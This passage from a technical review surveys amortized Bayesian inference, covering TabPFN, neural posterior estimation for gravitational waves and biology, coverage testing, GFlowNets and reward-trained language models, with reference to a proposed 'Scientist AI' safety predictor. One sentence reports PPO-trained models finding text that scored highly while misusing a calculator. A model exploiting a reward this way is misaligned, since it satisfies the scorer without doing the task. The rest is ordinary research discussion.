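Large tables are difficult because the standard design compares every row with every other row, so doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the work. Prediction is also slow, because the network has to process the training data each time. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN v2 needed 0.2 seconds for one prediction, while CatBoost needed 0.0002 seconds. A scientist would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter to a company that scores thousands of transactions a second.

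### Are the outputs coherent beliefs?

A Bayesian's forecasts have to fit together over time. After three heads, the forecast for the next toss is 4/5. If that toss is heads, the forecast rises to 5/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/6. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible new forecasts average

(4/5)(5/6) + (1/5)(4/6) = 4/5

which is the current forecast. This is called the martingale property. Someone who violates it expects to change their mind in a predictable direction, and so should have changed it already. Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the property into a test: have a model generate imaginary data from its own forecasts, add them to its input, and check whether its average forecast stays the same. According to the position paper, they found that language models did not satisfy it well.

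Müller, Reuter and colleagues ran a small version of this test on a prior-fitted network, using 100 simulated datasets. Its forecasts narrowed slightly over the first few imaginary points and then stabilized. The researchers say this narrowing should not happen with a true Bayesian. *TabMGP* (2025) cites several analyses showing that TabPFN's predictions need not have the martingale property.

These violations matter little to someone who wants one prediction per patient, but they would matter more to Scientist AI, whose Predictor is supposed to answer many related questions. If the Predictor put the probability of harm at 5 percent when asked directly, but its answers about each possible cause combined to give 15 percent, a developer wouldn't know which figure to use when deciding whether to block an action. Training on the log loss would remove such conflicts only if the loss reached its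 minimum.

### The forecast that prior-fitting will take over

The 2025 position paper predicts that prior-fitted networks "will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction" and create new ones. Its main argument is that computing power is growing much faster than the supply of real data in many fields, and that synthetic data are a way to turn computing power into training data. It also predicts that researchers will like specifying a model by writing a program that generates examples, and suggests that future networks could accept such a program as part of their input, without retraining. Several of its authors created TabPFN, and Hollmann was at Prior Labs, so they had an interest in these predictions coming true.

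The authors consider three objections. The first is that MCMC converges to the correct answer given enough computing time, while a trained network has no such guarantee. They accept that MCMC and variational inference still dominate Bayesian inference in general, but they don't expect this to last for prediction. The second is that comparing all pairs of rows takes so much computation that these networks are limited to small datasets. They reply that other Bayesian methods usually scale even worse, and the increase from 10,000 rows to a million within about 16 months has since supported them. The third is that the network's prediction doesn't show which explanation of the data lies behind it. The authors mostly offer research ideas in response, such as training the network to output the hidden variables too. Neural posterior estimation, a related method, already does this for scientists who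 mainly want to know those variables.

David Rügamer, who co-wrote the paper, later argued jointly with Sommer in 2026 that sampling should become the standard method for Bayesian neural networks. The two positions are compatible if prior-fitting is for small datasets that a simulator can imitate and sampling is for networks trained on a particular large dataset. But "most applications" would then cover much less than the phrase suggests. The paper's forecast, like many earlier ones, has no date. It looks right so far for tables, where prior-fitted networks have beaten both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods.

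Müller, Reuter and colleagues think non-Bayesian methods will probably always suit very large problems better, and they give language modeling, the area closest to Scientist AI, as an example. TabPFN offers some encouragement because its prior, like the one proposed for Scientist AI, ranges over causal models. Its causal graphs are random and don't represent any real system, yet training on them was enough to make good predictions about real patients and companies. This worked because each real table included hundreds or thousands of correct answers from the process being predicted, which can make up for a vague prior. Scientist AI may have no such answers when it has to judge whether a new kind of action would cause harm.

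## Simulation-based inference in the physical and life sciences

TabPFN fills in missing entries in a table, but scientists often want to infer quantities they can't observe directly, such as the masses of two colliding black holes. Much like TabPFN, neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated data, and the network outputs a posterior over these quantities. For one kind of signal, it has cut the analysis from hours to about a second. It is also a closer parallel to Scientist AI than TabPFN is, because nobody can look up the true masses to see whether the network was right, so researchers have had to find other checks.

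### From simulations to a posterior

Neural posterior estimation is a form of amortized inference. A researcher draws parameters θ from a prior, runs a simulator to produce data d, and trains a network on thousands or millions of these (θ, d) pairs to output a probability density q(θ | d). As with TabPFN, the average of −log q at the true parameter values is lowest when q is the exact posterior. The researcher then gives the trained network a real observation.

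This procedure needs no formula for the likelihood, which many simulators lack. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, point out that a simulated nerve cell can produce the same average firing rate in infinitely many ways. Computing the likelihood of that rate would mean averaging over all of them.

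The network's output has to be flexible, because a posterior can be curved or have several peaks. Most of the systems below use a normalizing flow, which draws random numbers from a simple distribution and passes them through a series of invertible transformations. The data determine the settings of each transformation. For the coin that landed heads three times, one transformation is enough. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1, and set θ = u^(1/4). Inverting this gives u = θ⁴, and the density of θ is

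q(θ) = du/dθ = 4θ³

which is the exact posterior. After 300 heads the flow would need θ = u^(1/301) instead, so the network has to learn how the exponent depends on the tosses. In the gravitational-wave system that Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) describe in *BilbyFlow*, one network compresses the detector data into a summary, and further networks use that summary to set the transformations. Training runs the flow backwards to find the density at the true parameters. Running it forwards produces thousands of samples in about a second.

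Flow matching, which Jonas Wildberger and colleagues applied to gravitational waves in 2023, replaces the series of transformations with continuous motion. The network learns a velocity for every point at every moment, and moving random noise points along these velocities turns them into samples from the posterior.

### Correcting the network's errors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time. Detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan pick them up when very dense objects collide. The signal from two black holes typically depends on 15 parameters, including their masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. MCMC and similar samplers can need millions of simulated signals to analyze one event, which takes hours to days, according to Pinchbeck and colleagues. They expect the next generation of detectors to find about one event a minute.

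The best-known neural alternative is DINGO (Deep INference for Gravitational-wave Observations). Its developers had shown by 2021 that it could be about as accurate as MCMC, but a user could confirm this for a new event only by running the slow sampler as well. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, solved this by giving each of the network's samples a weight:

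w = p(d | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | d)

Importance sampling corrects the network's samples by giving more weight to values it drew too rarely and less to values it drew too often. It requires a likelihood formula, which gravitational-wave researchers have. The sample efficiency, (Σw)² / (n Σw²) for n samples with weights w, is the fraction of samples effectively left after weighting.

Suppose a badly trained network still output a uniform distribution after three heads. Each sampled θ would get the weight θ³. The weighted average of the samples would be 4/5, the correct forecast, and the average weight would be 1/4, which is the evidence p(D). The efficiency would be 7/16, so 1,000 samples would be worth about 440 from the true posterior.

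But weighting can't restore values that the network never draws. If the network spread its samples evenly between 0 and 0.5, the weighted forecast would be 0.4, but the efficiency would still be 7/16. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) makes the correction conditional on the samples covering the posterior. DINGO's training discourages such gaps because the loss becomes infinite if the network gives the true parameters zero density.

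Dax and colleagues tested the correction on the black-hole merger GW151012. Before weighting, the network's posterior for one mass parameter differed from the MCMC result by 0.053. Researchers regard results that differ by up to 0.002 on this scale as indistinguishable. After weighting, the largest difference for any parameter was 0.0022. They then analyzed 42 mergers with two models of the signal. The median efficiency was 10.9 percent with the faster model and 4.4 percent with the slower one, while standard samplers typically reach about 0.1 percent.

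Low efficiency also served as a warning that DINGO's results might be unreliable. Efficiency fell to about 0.001 percent when DINGO analyzed a burst of detector noise with no signal, and to about 0.01 percent on inputs deliberately corrupted to mislead the network. An ordinary classifier provides no such warning when given an unfamiliar image.

The correction now takes most of the computing time. Pinchbeck and colleagues analyzed 38 mergers with their own system. The 29 with an efficiency above 1 percent took between 3 minutes and 1.5 hours. The other nine took up to 35 hours, so the network may save little time for about a quarter of the events. Better data can even make the problem harder. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) found that the median efficiency on simulated signals fell from 26.9 percent with one detector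 to 3.3 percent with three. Additional detectors narrow the posterior, which makes it harder for a flow to match.

### A neutron-star merger in one second

Speed matters most for neutron-star mergers, which can also produce light. When detectors picked up the merger GW170817 in 2017, astronomers took 11 hours to find its light. With a faster estimate of its position, they could have known where to look sooner. But neutron-star signals last for minutes, and the original DINGO became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds.

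Dax, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, got around this with some physics. As the stars spiral inward, the frequency of the wave rises in a pattern that depends mainly on the chirp mass:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Two stars of 1.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of about 1.22 solar masses. If researchers roughly know the chirp mass, they can cancel most of the signal's oscillation. The rest varies slowly enough to store at lower resolution, which shrinks the data about a hundredfold.

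*Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, a preprint by Dax, Green and colleagues (2024), describes one network trained on many narrow ranges of chirp mass and given the applicable range as an input, because a signal's chirp mass isn't known in advance. For a new signal, the system tries up to 241 overlapping ranges with ten samples each and keeps the best match. This search takes less than a second.

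The full analysis, including the correction, then estimates all 17 parameters in about a second. For GW170817, it reproduced the published results with an efficiency of 10.8 percent. In simulations, it reduced the area of sky to search by about 30 percent compared with BAYESTAR, the approximate method astronomers use for quick alerts. It can also analyze a signal before the stars collide.

| Analysis | Unknown parameters | Conventional method | Trained network with correction |
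| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-hole merger, faster signal model | 15 | Hours to days | Usually under 1 hour |
| Black-hole merger, slower signal model | 15 | Several months | About 10 hours |
| Neutron-star merger | 17 | 2 hours | About 1 second |

These times leave out training, which took 9.5 days on eight GPUs for the flexible version by Kofler and colleagues. They also leave out the removal of a loud burst of noise that overlapped GW170817 in one detector, because Dax and colleagues used data that other researchers had already cleaned. A live system would have to remove such noise just as quickly.

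Scientists now use DINGO for new research. In *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026), Gupte, Miller and colleagues used it for most of the 84 black-hole mergers they searched for signs of elongated orbits. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), DINGO closely matched the results of a conventional test of relativity that had taken 177 hours on 32 processor cores. But researchers still typically use conventional samplers, whose results Pinchbeck and colleagues describe as the gold standard. Ten years after George Papamakarios and Iain Murray published an early version of neural posterior estimation in 2016, researchers in this field use the method, but it has not replaced its predecessors.

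### Ion channels, crabs and human muscles

Biologists often have a simulator but no likelihood formula. Gonçalves and colleagues studied ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into and out of nerve cells. Their simulator had eight unknown parameters, and they summarized its output with 55 numbers. Running a million simulations took about 1,000 processor-hours, and training a neural network on them took another 150. The network then needed less than 10 milliseconds per posterior, so they could apply it to 350 published channel models in a few seconds. The simulations and training averaged about 3.3 processor-hours per channel model.

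In a check that reran the simulator with parameters drawn from each posterior, the new output had a correlation above 0.98 with the original for more than 90 percent of the models. In one case where the shapes didn't match, fitting the simulator directly didn't improve the match, which suggested that the simulator itself couldn't produce the right shape.

Their study of a small nerve circuit in a crab's stomach shows why a scientist might want a posterior instead of one good fit. The circuit drives a regular rhythm, and the model of it has 31 unknown parameters. The network found very different parameter settings that produced almost the same rhythm, along with a continuous path between two of them that preserved it. When the researchers drew each parameter separately from its own plausible range, the model rarely produced the rhythm, because the parameters have to compensate for one another.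 A point estimate would not have revealed the alternative settings or this compensation.

A later study, *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles*, used the method on recordings from people. It estimated how strongly active motor neurons suppress themselves and their neighbors through the spinal cord. The researchers used a standard five-transformation flow from a public software package and retrained it from several random starts. The posteriors were broadly the same each time, varying most where they were already wide. Biologists can therefore use the method without designing a network, though they still have to build the simulator.

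### Coverage tests and overconfidence

Most biologists can't correct their networks with importance sampling, because they can't compute the likelihood. They can still check the networks with a coverage test. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and uses the network to compute a region that should contain the parameters with 90 percent probability. After thousands of repetitions, about 90 percent of the regions should contain the true values. If only 70 percent do, the network is overconfident.

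Simulation-based calibration is a similar test that uses ranks. For each simulated dataset, the researcher draws, say, 99 values of a parameter from the network's posterior and finds the true value's rank among them. If the posteriors are right, the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. If they are too narrow, it ranks near the bottom or top too often.

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran coverage tests on seven algorithms, including neural posterior estimation and older methods that don't use neural networks. The seven test problems ranged from a toy example to epidemics and gravitational waves, with up to three unknown parameters. They gave the algorithms between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and tested each amortized network on at least 5,000 new datasets.

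Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. More simulations generally helped but did not guarantee good coverage. Methods that approximate one posterior at a time tended to give the worst results, especially with few simulations, the situation they were designed for. They are also hard to test because each new dataset requires another full run. Testing one took about 2,800 processor-days on average, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

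Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently improved coverage, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Researchers can also relabel a network's regions, reporting its "97 percent" regions as 90 percent regions if 90 percent of them contain the true values. Hermans and colleagues also called for methods that err on the side of caution, because wrongly excluding the truth does more damage in science than failing to exclude a false value. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that returns to these results, argues that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior. Caution is useful for a similar reason in a system that blocks dangerous actions, although too much of it would block useful actions too.

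A network can pass a coverage test without producing accurate posteriors. One that ignores the data and always outputs the prior will pass. The test also averages over the whole prior, so regions that are too wide for common cases can offset regions that are too narrow for rare ones. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Because every test dataset comes from the simulator, the test also can't reveal that the simulator is wrong.

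### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose a scale has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 grams, but the simulator uses 1 gram. With a flat prior, a perfectly trained network gives 90 percent intervals of about ±1.6 grams. These intervals pass a coverage test on simulated weighings, but they contain the true weight in only 59 percent of real ones. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because its likelihood uses the same 1 gram.

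Gravitational-wave researchers made a milder version of this mistake. They fade each data segment in and out before analyzing it, and their standard likelihood included a factor to compensate for the lost power. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) showed that this factor biases the results. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the methods paper for the official catalog of detections, lists five analysis codes that contained the error. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) reports that in one test of relativity, correcting the error widened the posteriors by 7 percent and lowered the Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data, by 21 percent. Kofler and colleagues write that the 2022 DINGO study also handled the factor incorrectly, which probably lowered its efficiency. DINGO's close agreement with MCMC had therefore not exposed the problem.

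Mistakes about unusual noise can matter much more. For the merger GW200129, Gupte and colleagues report that the Bayes factor in favor of an elongated orbit ranges from about 6 to about 83,000, depending on how researchers remove a burst of noise from the data. Given their prior odds of around 0.006 for a measurably elongated orbit, the probability would be about 3 percent at the low end of that range and over 99 percent at the high end. A faster or more accurate posterior for either version of the data would not show which version is right.

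A wrong simulator may also produce no simulations that resemble the real observation. The network then has to extrapolate, and its posterior becomes unreliable, as Kelly and Frazier (2026) explain in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*. In physics, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) warn in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that not all methods report more uncertainty in such cases.

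Researchers have proposed several repairs. Kelly and Frazier fit a more robust posterior and concentrate training on simulations that resemble the observation. This improved accuracy and calibration in two synthetic examples and one real one, but it loses much of the benefit of amortization because the training is specific to one observation. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) keeps the trained network unchanged and adjusts the data summary it receives. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) aims to combine the speed of amortization with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) had already proposed training DINGO on synthetic noise to handle changes in detector noise.

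Another approach gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power β below 1. In the scale example, β = 1/4 gives exactly the right intervals, because it quadruples the assumed variance. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains one network for many values of β, so a user can quickly see how much the posterior depends on β. But the user still has to choose β, and the right choice depends on how wrong the simulator is.

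### Why the successes are hard to copy

Neural posterior estimation has worked best where scientists already had a simulator they trusted. General relativity predicts the signal from two black holes very precisely, and the remaining difficulty comes largely from detector noise. Dax and colleagues also needed the physics to compress the neutron-star data, because they considered the full problem too hard for existing networks. Scientist AI would have to learn its model of the world, and internal checks could miss mistakes in that model, just as they can miss mistakes in a simulator.

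The successful cases also had few unknowns, between 8 and 31 in the examples with detailed results. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with independent parameters, and the network's approximation is 20 percent too wide in every direction. Importance sampling then has an efficiency of about 95 percent for one parameter and 48 percent for 15, which is excellent. For 1,000 parameters, it yields one effective sample for every 2 × 10²¹ draws. An explanation of a political crisis or a new disease could easily involve thousands of uncertain facts. Scientist AI therefore could not rely on importance sampling to correct whole explanations unless its network was far more accurate on each part.

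Haußmann and colleagues note that researchers can compare a predicted observation with what happens, but can't check an estimate of a hidden parameter this way. Physicists can at least rerun their simulator with the estimated parameters and see whether its output matches the data. Scientist AI could do this only with a model it had learned itself.

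## GFlowNets and other learned samplers: what amortized inference loses

TabPFN and DINGO were trained on simulations with known answers, but nobody has such a simulator for most questions about the world. We may still be able to score a proposed explanation by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, but there are far too many explanations to score them all. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that learns to propose explanations with probabilities proportional to their scores. Bengio's 2025 proposal for Scientist AI suggested using such samplers, so their record is more relevant to its timeline than that of weight posteriors.

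### A lamp with two explanations

Suppose a lamp doesn't light. The prior probability is 6 percent that the bulb has blown and 2 percent that the power is out, and either would explain the dark lamp. If we ignore other causes and the chance of both at once, the scores are 0.06 and 0.02. They add up to 0.08, which is the evidence p(D), so the posterior is 75 percent for the bulb and 25 percent for the power cut.

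Reinforcement learning usually trains a network to maximize average reward. If the scores were the rewards, the network would learn to pick the bulb as the cause every time, whereas a GFlowNet should pick it three times out of four.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), by Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, introduced the method for generating molecules. The network builds an object in steps, such as adding one piece to a molecule. The possible steps are like pipes carrying water. In the lamp example, 0.08 units enter at the start, 0.06 flow out at the bulb and 0.02 at the power cut. At each fork, the network picks a branch with probability proportional to the flow through it. If the flow into every intermediate point equals the flow out, the network samples finished objects in proportion to their scores.

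The total flow, Z, is the same sum over all explanations that makes Bayesian inference hard, so the network has to learn it too. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave a condition that a computer can check on one path at a time:

Z · P_F(path) = R(x) · P_B(path | x)

Here P_F is the probability that the network takes the path, R(x) is the score of the object x at the end of the path, and P_B is the share of x's flow that belongs to this path. A sentence written from left to right has only one path, so P_B is 1. Chemists can assemble a molecule in many orders, and a sampler that didn't correct for this would favor molecules with many routes. If two routes led to the blown bulb and one to the power cut, such a sampler would pick the bulb six times out of seven.

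Training minimizes the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. Suppose the network starts with Z = 0.1 and gives each explanation 50 percent. The left side is 0.05 for both paths, so the loss is 0.03 for the bulb and 0.84 for the power cut. Both losses reach zero only when Z is 0.08 and the probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. The training paths can come from anywhere, including old attempts or another network, as long as they eventually include every possible path.

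### Hidden reasoning in language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied GFlowNets to text, with the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as the hidden variable. A language model can score a finished chain by the probability it gives to the question, reasoning and answer together. But it generates text from left to right, so it can't directly sample the reasoning that would lead to a given answer. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to do this by training adapters instead of changing all the weights.

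In one test, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had to generate random whole numbers up to 100, so the correct distribution was known to be uniform. The model strongly favored some numbers. Training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular reward-maximizing method, taught it to produce valid numbers but left the bias in place, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training almost completely removed the bias, reducing the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001, but the task had only about a hundred possible outputs.

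The main experiments measured accuracy. In the first, GPT-J classified sentences about films as subjective or not, using a majority vote over ten sampled chains of reasoning. In the second, it did addition and subtraction with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time.

| Task | GFlowNet fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film sentences, 10 labeled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | – |
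| Film sentences, 20 labeled examples | 81.1% | 69.1% | – |
| Film sentences, 50 labeled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Arithmetic with three numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| Arithmetic with four numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Arithmetic with five numbers, not in training | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

The arithmetic gains are large. PPO did badly partly because it found text that the language model scored highly but that misused the calculator. With the film sentences, the advantage disappeared by 50 examples, which fits the usual argument that averaging helps most when data are scarce. Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, to fill in missing sentences in stories. GPT-4 rated the resulting sentences 3.4 on average, against 2.7 for those produced after supervised fine-tuning.

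These accuracy scores don't measure how close the samples were to the true posterior, which nobody could compute. That posterior was also defined by the language model, so it inherited all of the model's mistakes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination or miscalibration.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

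When a network outputs an approximate posterior q instead of the true posterior p, its error has two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)]

Here q* is the best distribution of the permitted shape for this query. The first term is the approximation gap, which remains even if someone optimizes q for this query alone. The rest is the amortization gap, the accuracy lost because one network is used for every query.

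The earlier target has equal peaks at −3 and +3. The single bell curve that minimizes the reverse divergence sits on one peak, leaving an approximation gap of about 0.69. If the shared network centers its curve at 3.5 instead of 3, the divergence rises by about 0.13, which is the amortization gap.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps by optimizing the approximate posterior separately for each image and comparing the result with the network's output. They trained models with a simple Gaussian and with a more flexible distribution:

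| Images | Approximation gap, Gaussian | Amortization gap, Gaussian | Approximation gap, flexible | Amortization gap, flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified colors | 14.8 | 37.5 | 1.6 | 42.1 |

On the hardest images, the flexible distribution nearly eliminated the approximation gap but did not reduce the larger amortization gap. With the Gaussian, a bigger network reduced the amortization gap on the clothing images from 4.2 to 3.1.

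More recent work suggests that better designs and more training can shrink the gap. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces part of the gap to summarizing a dataset by a simple average. In its experiments, ten times as much data made the gap about 6 times smaller with averaging, and about 56 times smaller with a summary that also recorded how features vary together. In *CogFormer* (2026), single networks trained to cover whole families of models had errors within about 15 percent of those of specialized networks. They were noticeably worse at capturing how parameters depend on one another, though more simulations reduced the difference.

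These newer measurements come from networks trained on simulated data. A sampler that learns only from scores has a further problem, and a more flexible distribution may not solve it. Mittal and colleagues found in experiments with simple posteriors that normalizing flows helped a lot under the forward divergence but only slightly under the reverse one. A GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples in effect minimizes a reverse divergence.

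### Why a missing explanation leaves no trace

Suppose that, early in training, the lamp network starts sampling only the blown bulb and learns Z = 0.06. On the only path it samples, Z · P_F = 0.06 · 1, which equals the score. The loss is therefore zero, and training stops changing the network, even though it gives the blown bulb a probability of 100 percent instead of the correct 75 percent. Comparing Z with its correct value, 0.08, would reveal the error, but the network learned Z from samples that included only the blown bulb.

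A real network rarely gives a path a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so low that the network almost never samples the path. If an explanation takes ten steps, and the network has a 10 percent chance of making the right choice at each, it will reach that explanation on average once in 10 billion attempts. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, point out that larger batches barely help, because every attempt comes from the same biased network. Their main experiments used 262 million attempts in total, which would give about a 3 percent chance of finding such an explanation even once.

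Training can make the problem worse. In *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025), a sampler had to learn the likely states of a 24-by-24 grid of magnets, in which nearly all the magnets point up or nearly all point down. It quickly settled on one of the two patterns, and learning from its own samples reinforced that pattern. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) warn in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* that a network can lower its average loss by avoiding the places where it makes errors instead of fixing them. Standard GFlowNet training leaves out this effect, and their method reverses it by pushing the network to explore where its errors are large.

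Younis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, divide the work among several GFlowNets. A classifier learns which network should handle which region, and each network's score for an object is the original score multiplied by the classifier's probability for that network. Combining the networks in proportion to their learned values of Z gives the original target exactly, if each one learns its part. On a genome design task with 1,024 best solutions, 64 such networks covered 39 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for 64 independent networks and 20 percent for 64 copies that shared their updates, all with the same total number of attempts. This is clear progress, but even the best method missed most of the solutions. Dividing the work didn't help when solutions were few and far apart, because the networks had trouble reaching any of them.

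### Checking for missing peaks

Users could tell from low sample efficiency when DINGO's posteriors didn't fit, but this check can fail completely when a sampler covers one peak well and ignores the others. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a sampler that matched one of eight peaks exactly. It missed 87 percent of the target's probability, yet its efficiency was about 0.99. Trained normalizing flows that found two of the eight peaks missed 78 to 87 percent, with efficiencies of 0.91 to 0.97. Efficiency stays high because such a sampler has nearly the right proportions within the regions it visits, so the correction weights are almost equal.

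Xu proposes a separate search for peaks. It starts from many scattered points, climbs to nearby peaks, uses the curvature of each peak to estimate how much probability it holds, and checks whether the sampler ever reaches it. On artificial targets, the search estimated the missing probability to within 0.001 and used 2.7 percent as much computation as training the sampler. A standard alternative used 70 to 280 percent and was less accurate.

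However, Xu proves that no check with a finite number of evaluations can guarantee that no peak is missing, because another could always lie between the points evaluated. In one test with only 32 starting points, the search found four of the eight peaks, and its main warning signs did not trigger. The method also needs the slope and curvature of the score, which are not directly available for sentences. Because every question has its own posterior, a sampler that answers many kinds of question would need a new check for each question.

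### Reward training and diversity

Developers of language models have a related problem. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is yes 70 percent of the time and no 30 percent of the time. A model trained to predict answers should learn those proportions, and answering in those proportions would make it right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering yes would make it right 70 percent of the time, so training for reward pushes the model to always answer yes.

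Several recent papers report a loss of diversity in practice. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that rewards a model for answers that score higher than its other attempts. Three measures of diversity fell on all six mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one measure fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

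It is less clear how much losing diversity hurts the model's ability to find solutions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a reward-trained model solved 66.8 percent of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 68.3 percent for the original model. A hybrid of the two solved 72.5 percent and nearly matched the reward-trained model on a single attempt. The paper cautions that these results don't establish loss of diversity as the cause.

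GFlowNets are one possible remedy, but they compete with simpler ones. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses the forward divergence to keep the model close to its original version. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tunes models for variety without any reward, and increased the share of programming problems solved at least once in 100 or more attempts by 11 to 12.5 percentage points. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the reward within ordinary reinforcement learning, and argues that flow-based methods usually need extra networks or unusual training procedures. GFlowNets also don't reliably preserve variety in language models. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained with GFlowNets often begin different answers with almost the same words,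 or favor answers that are too long or too short.

### FlowRL and GFlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, brought the GFlowNet approach to the training of reasoning models. Their target for an answer y is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y))

where π_ref is the original model, r is the reward and β controls how much the reward matters. Suppose the original model gives one correct proof 6 percent, another correct proof 2 percent and wrong answers the remaining 92 percent. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β = 8, the target gives the two proofs about 75 and 25 percent, and wrong answers 0.4 percent. So the model should become far more accurate without forgetting the second proof.

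A year later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that FlowRL was unstable in larger models. FlowRL uses a small extra network to estimate Z for each problem. That network starts from random weights and has only a few hundred training steps to learn. GFlowRL instead estimates log Z by averaging over the 16 answers that the model writes for each problem anyway. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

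| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% | – |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 74.5% | – | 75.8% | Failed | 78.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 81.3% | – | 82.4% | Failed | 83.4% |

The first row isn't quite a fair comparison, because the other methods' results come from Zhu and colleagues' earlier published runs, which trained with 8 answers per problem instead of 16. In the last row, GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, so its lead of about one point may understate its advantage.

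Variety also increased. On a five-point scale, with another language model as judge, GRPO scored 1.2, PPO 1.2, FlowRL 2.6 and GFlowRL 3.9.

These results show that the training methods are useful, but not that the models learned the target distribution. Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's estimate of Z with random noise, and the average score of the 7-billion-weight model rose slightly, from 35.6 to 36.2 percent. Z is supposed to make the probabilities correct, so FlowRL's gains evidently came from something else. On an artificial target with three peaks, FlowRL spread its samples almost evenly and did not reproduce the peaks. Both methods also adjust for the length of each answer to keep training stable, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts the target when lengths vary.

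GFlowRL's estimate of Z has the same weakness as the lamp network. If all 16 answers use the same proof, the estimate is consistent with that proof, and the loss gives no sign that another proof exists.

### What extra computation can fix

A developer can close the amortization gap by using more computation on each query. For the hardest images in the 2018 study, optimizing separately for each image reduced the flexible distribution's total error from 43.7 to 1.6. This took at least 1,000 optimization steps per image, with 100 samples in each step, while the network alone needs a single pass. The study used that much computation to measure the gap carefully, and practical methods can use less. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the network's output and refining it. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*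 (2026) avoids the extra steps by using a second network to adjust the first one for each input, which narrowed the gap on synthetic and real data.

Refinement improves the fit around the peak the network has already found, but it usually won't find another. If the peaks are at 3 and −3, a curve centered at 3.5 will move to 3 and miss the peak at −3.

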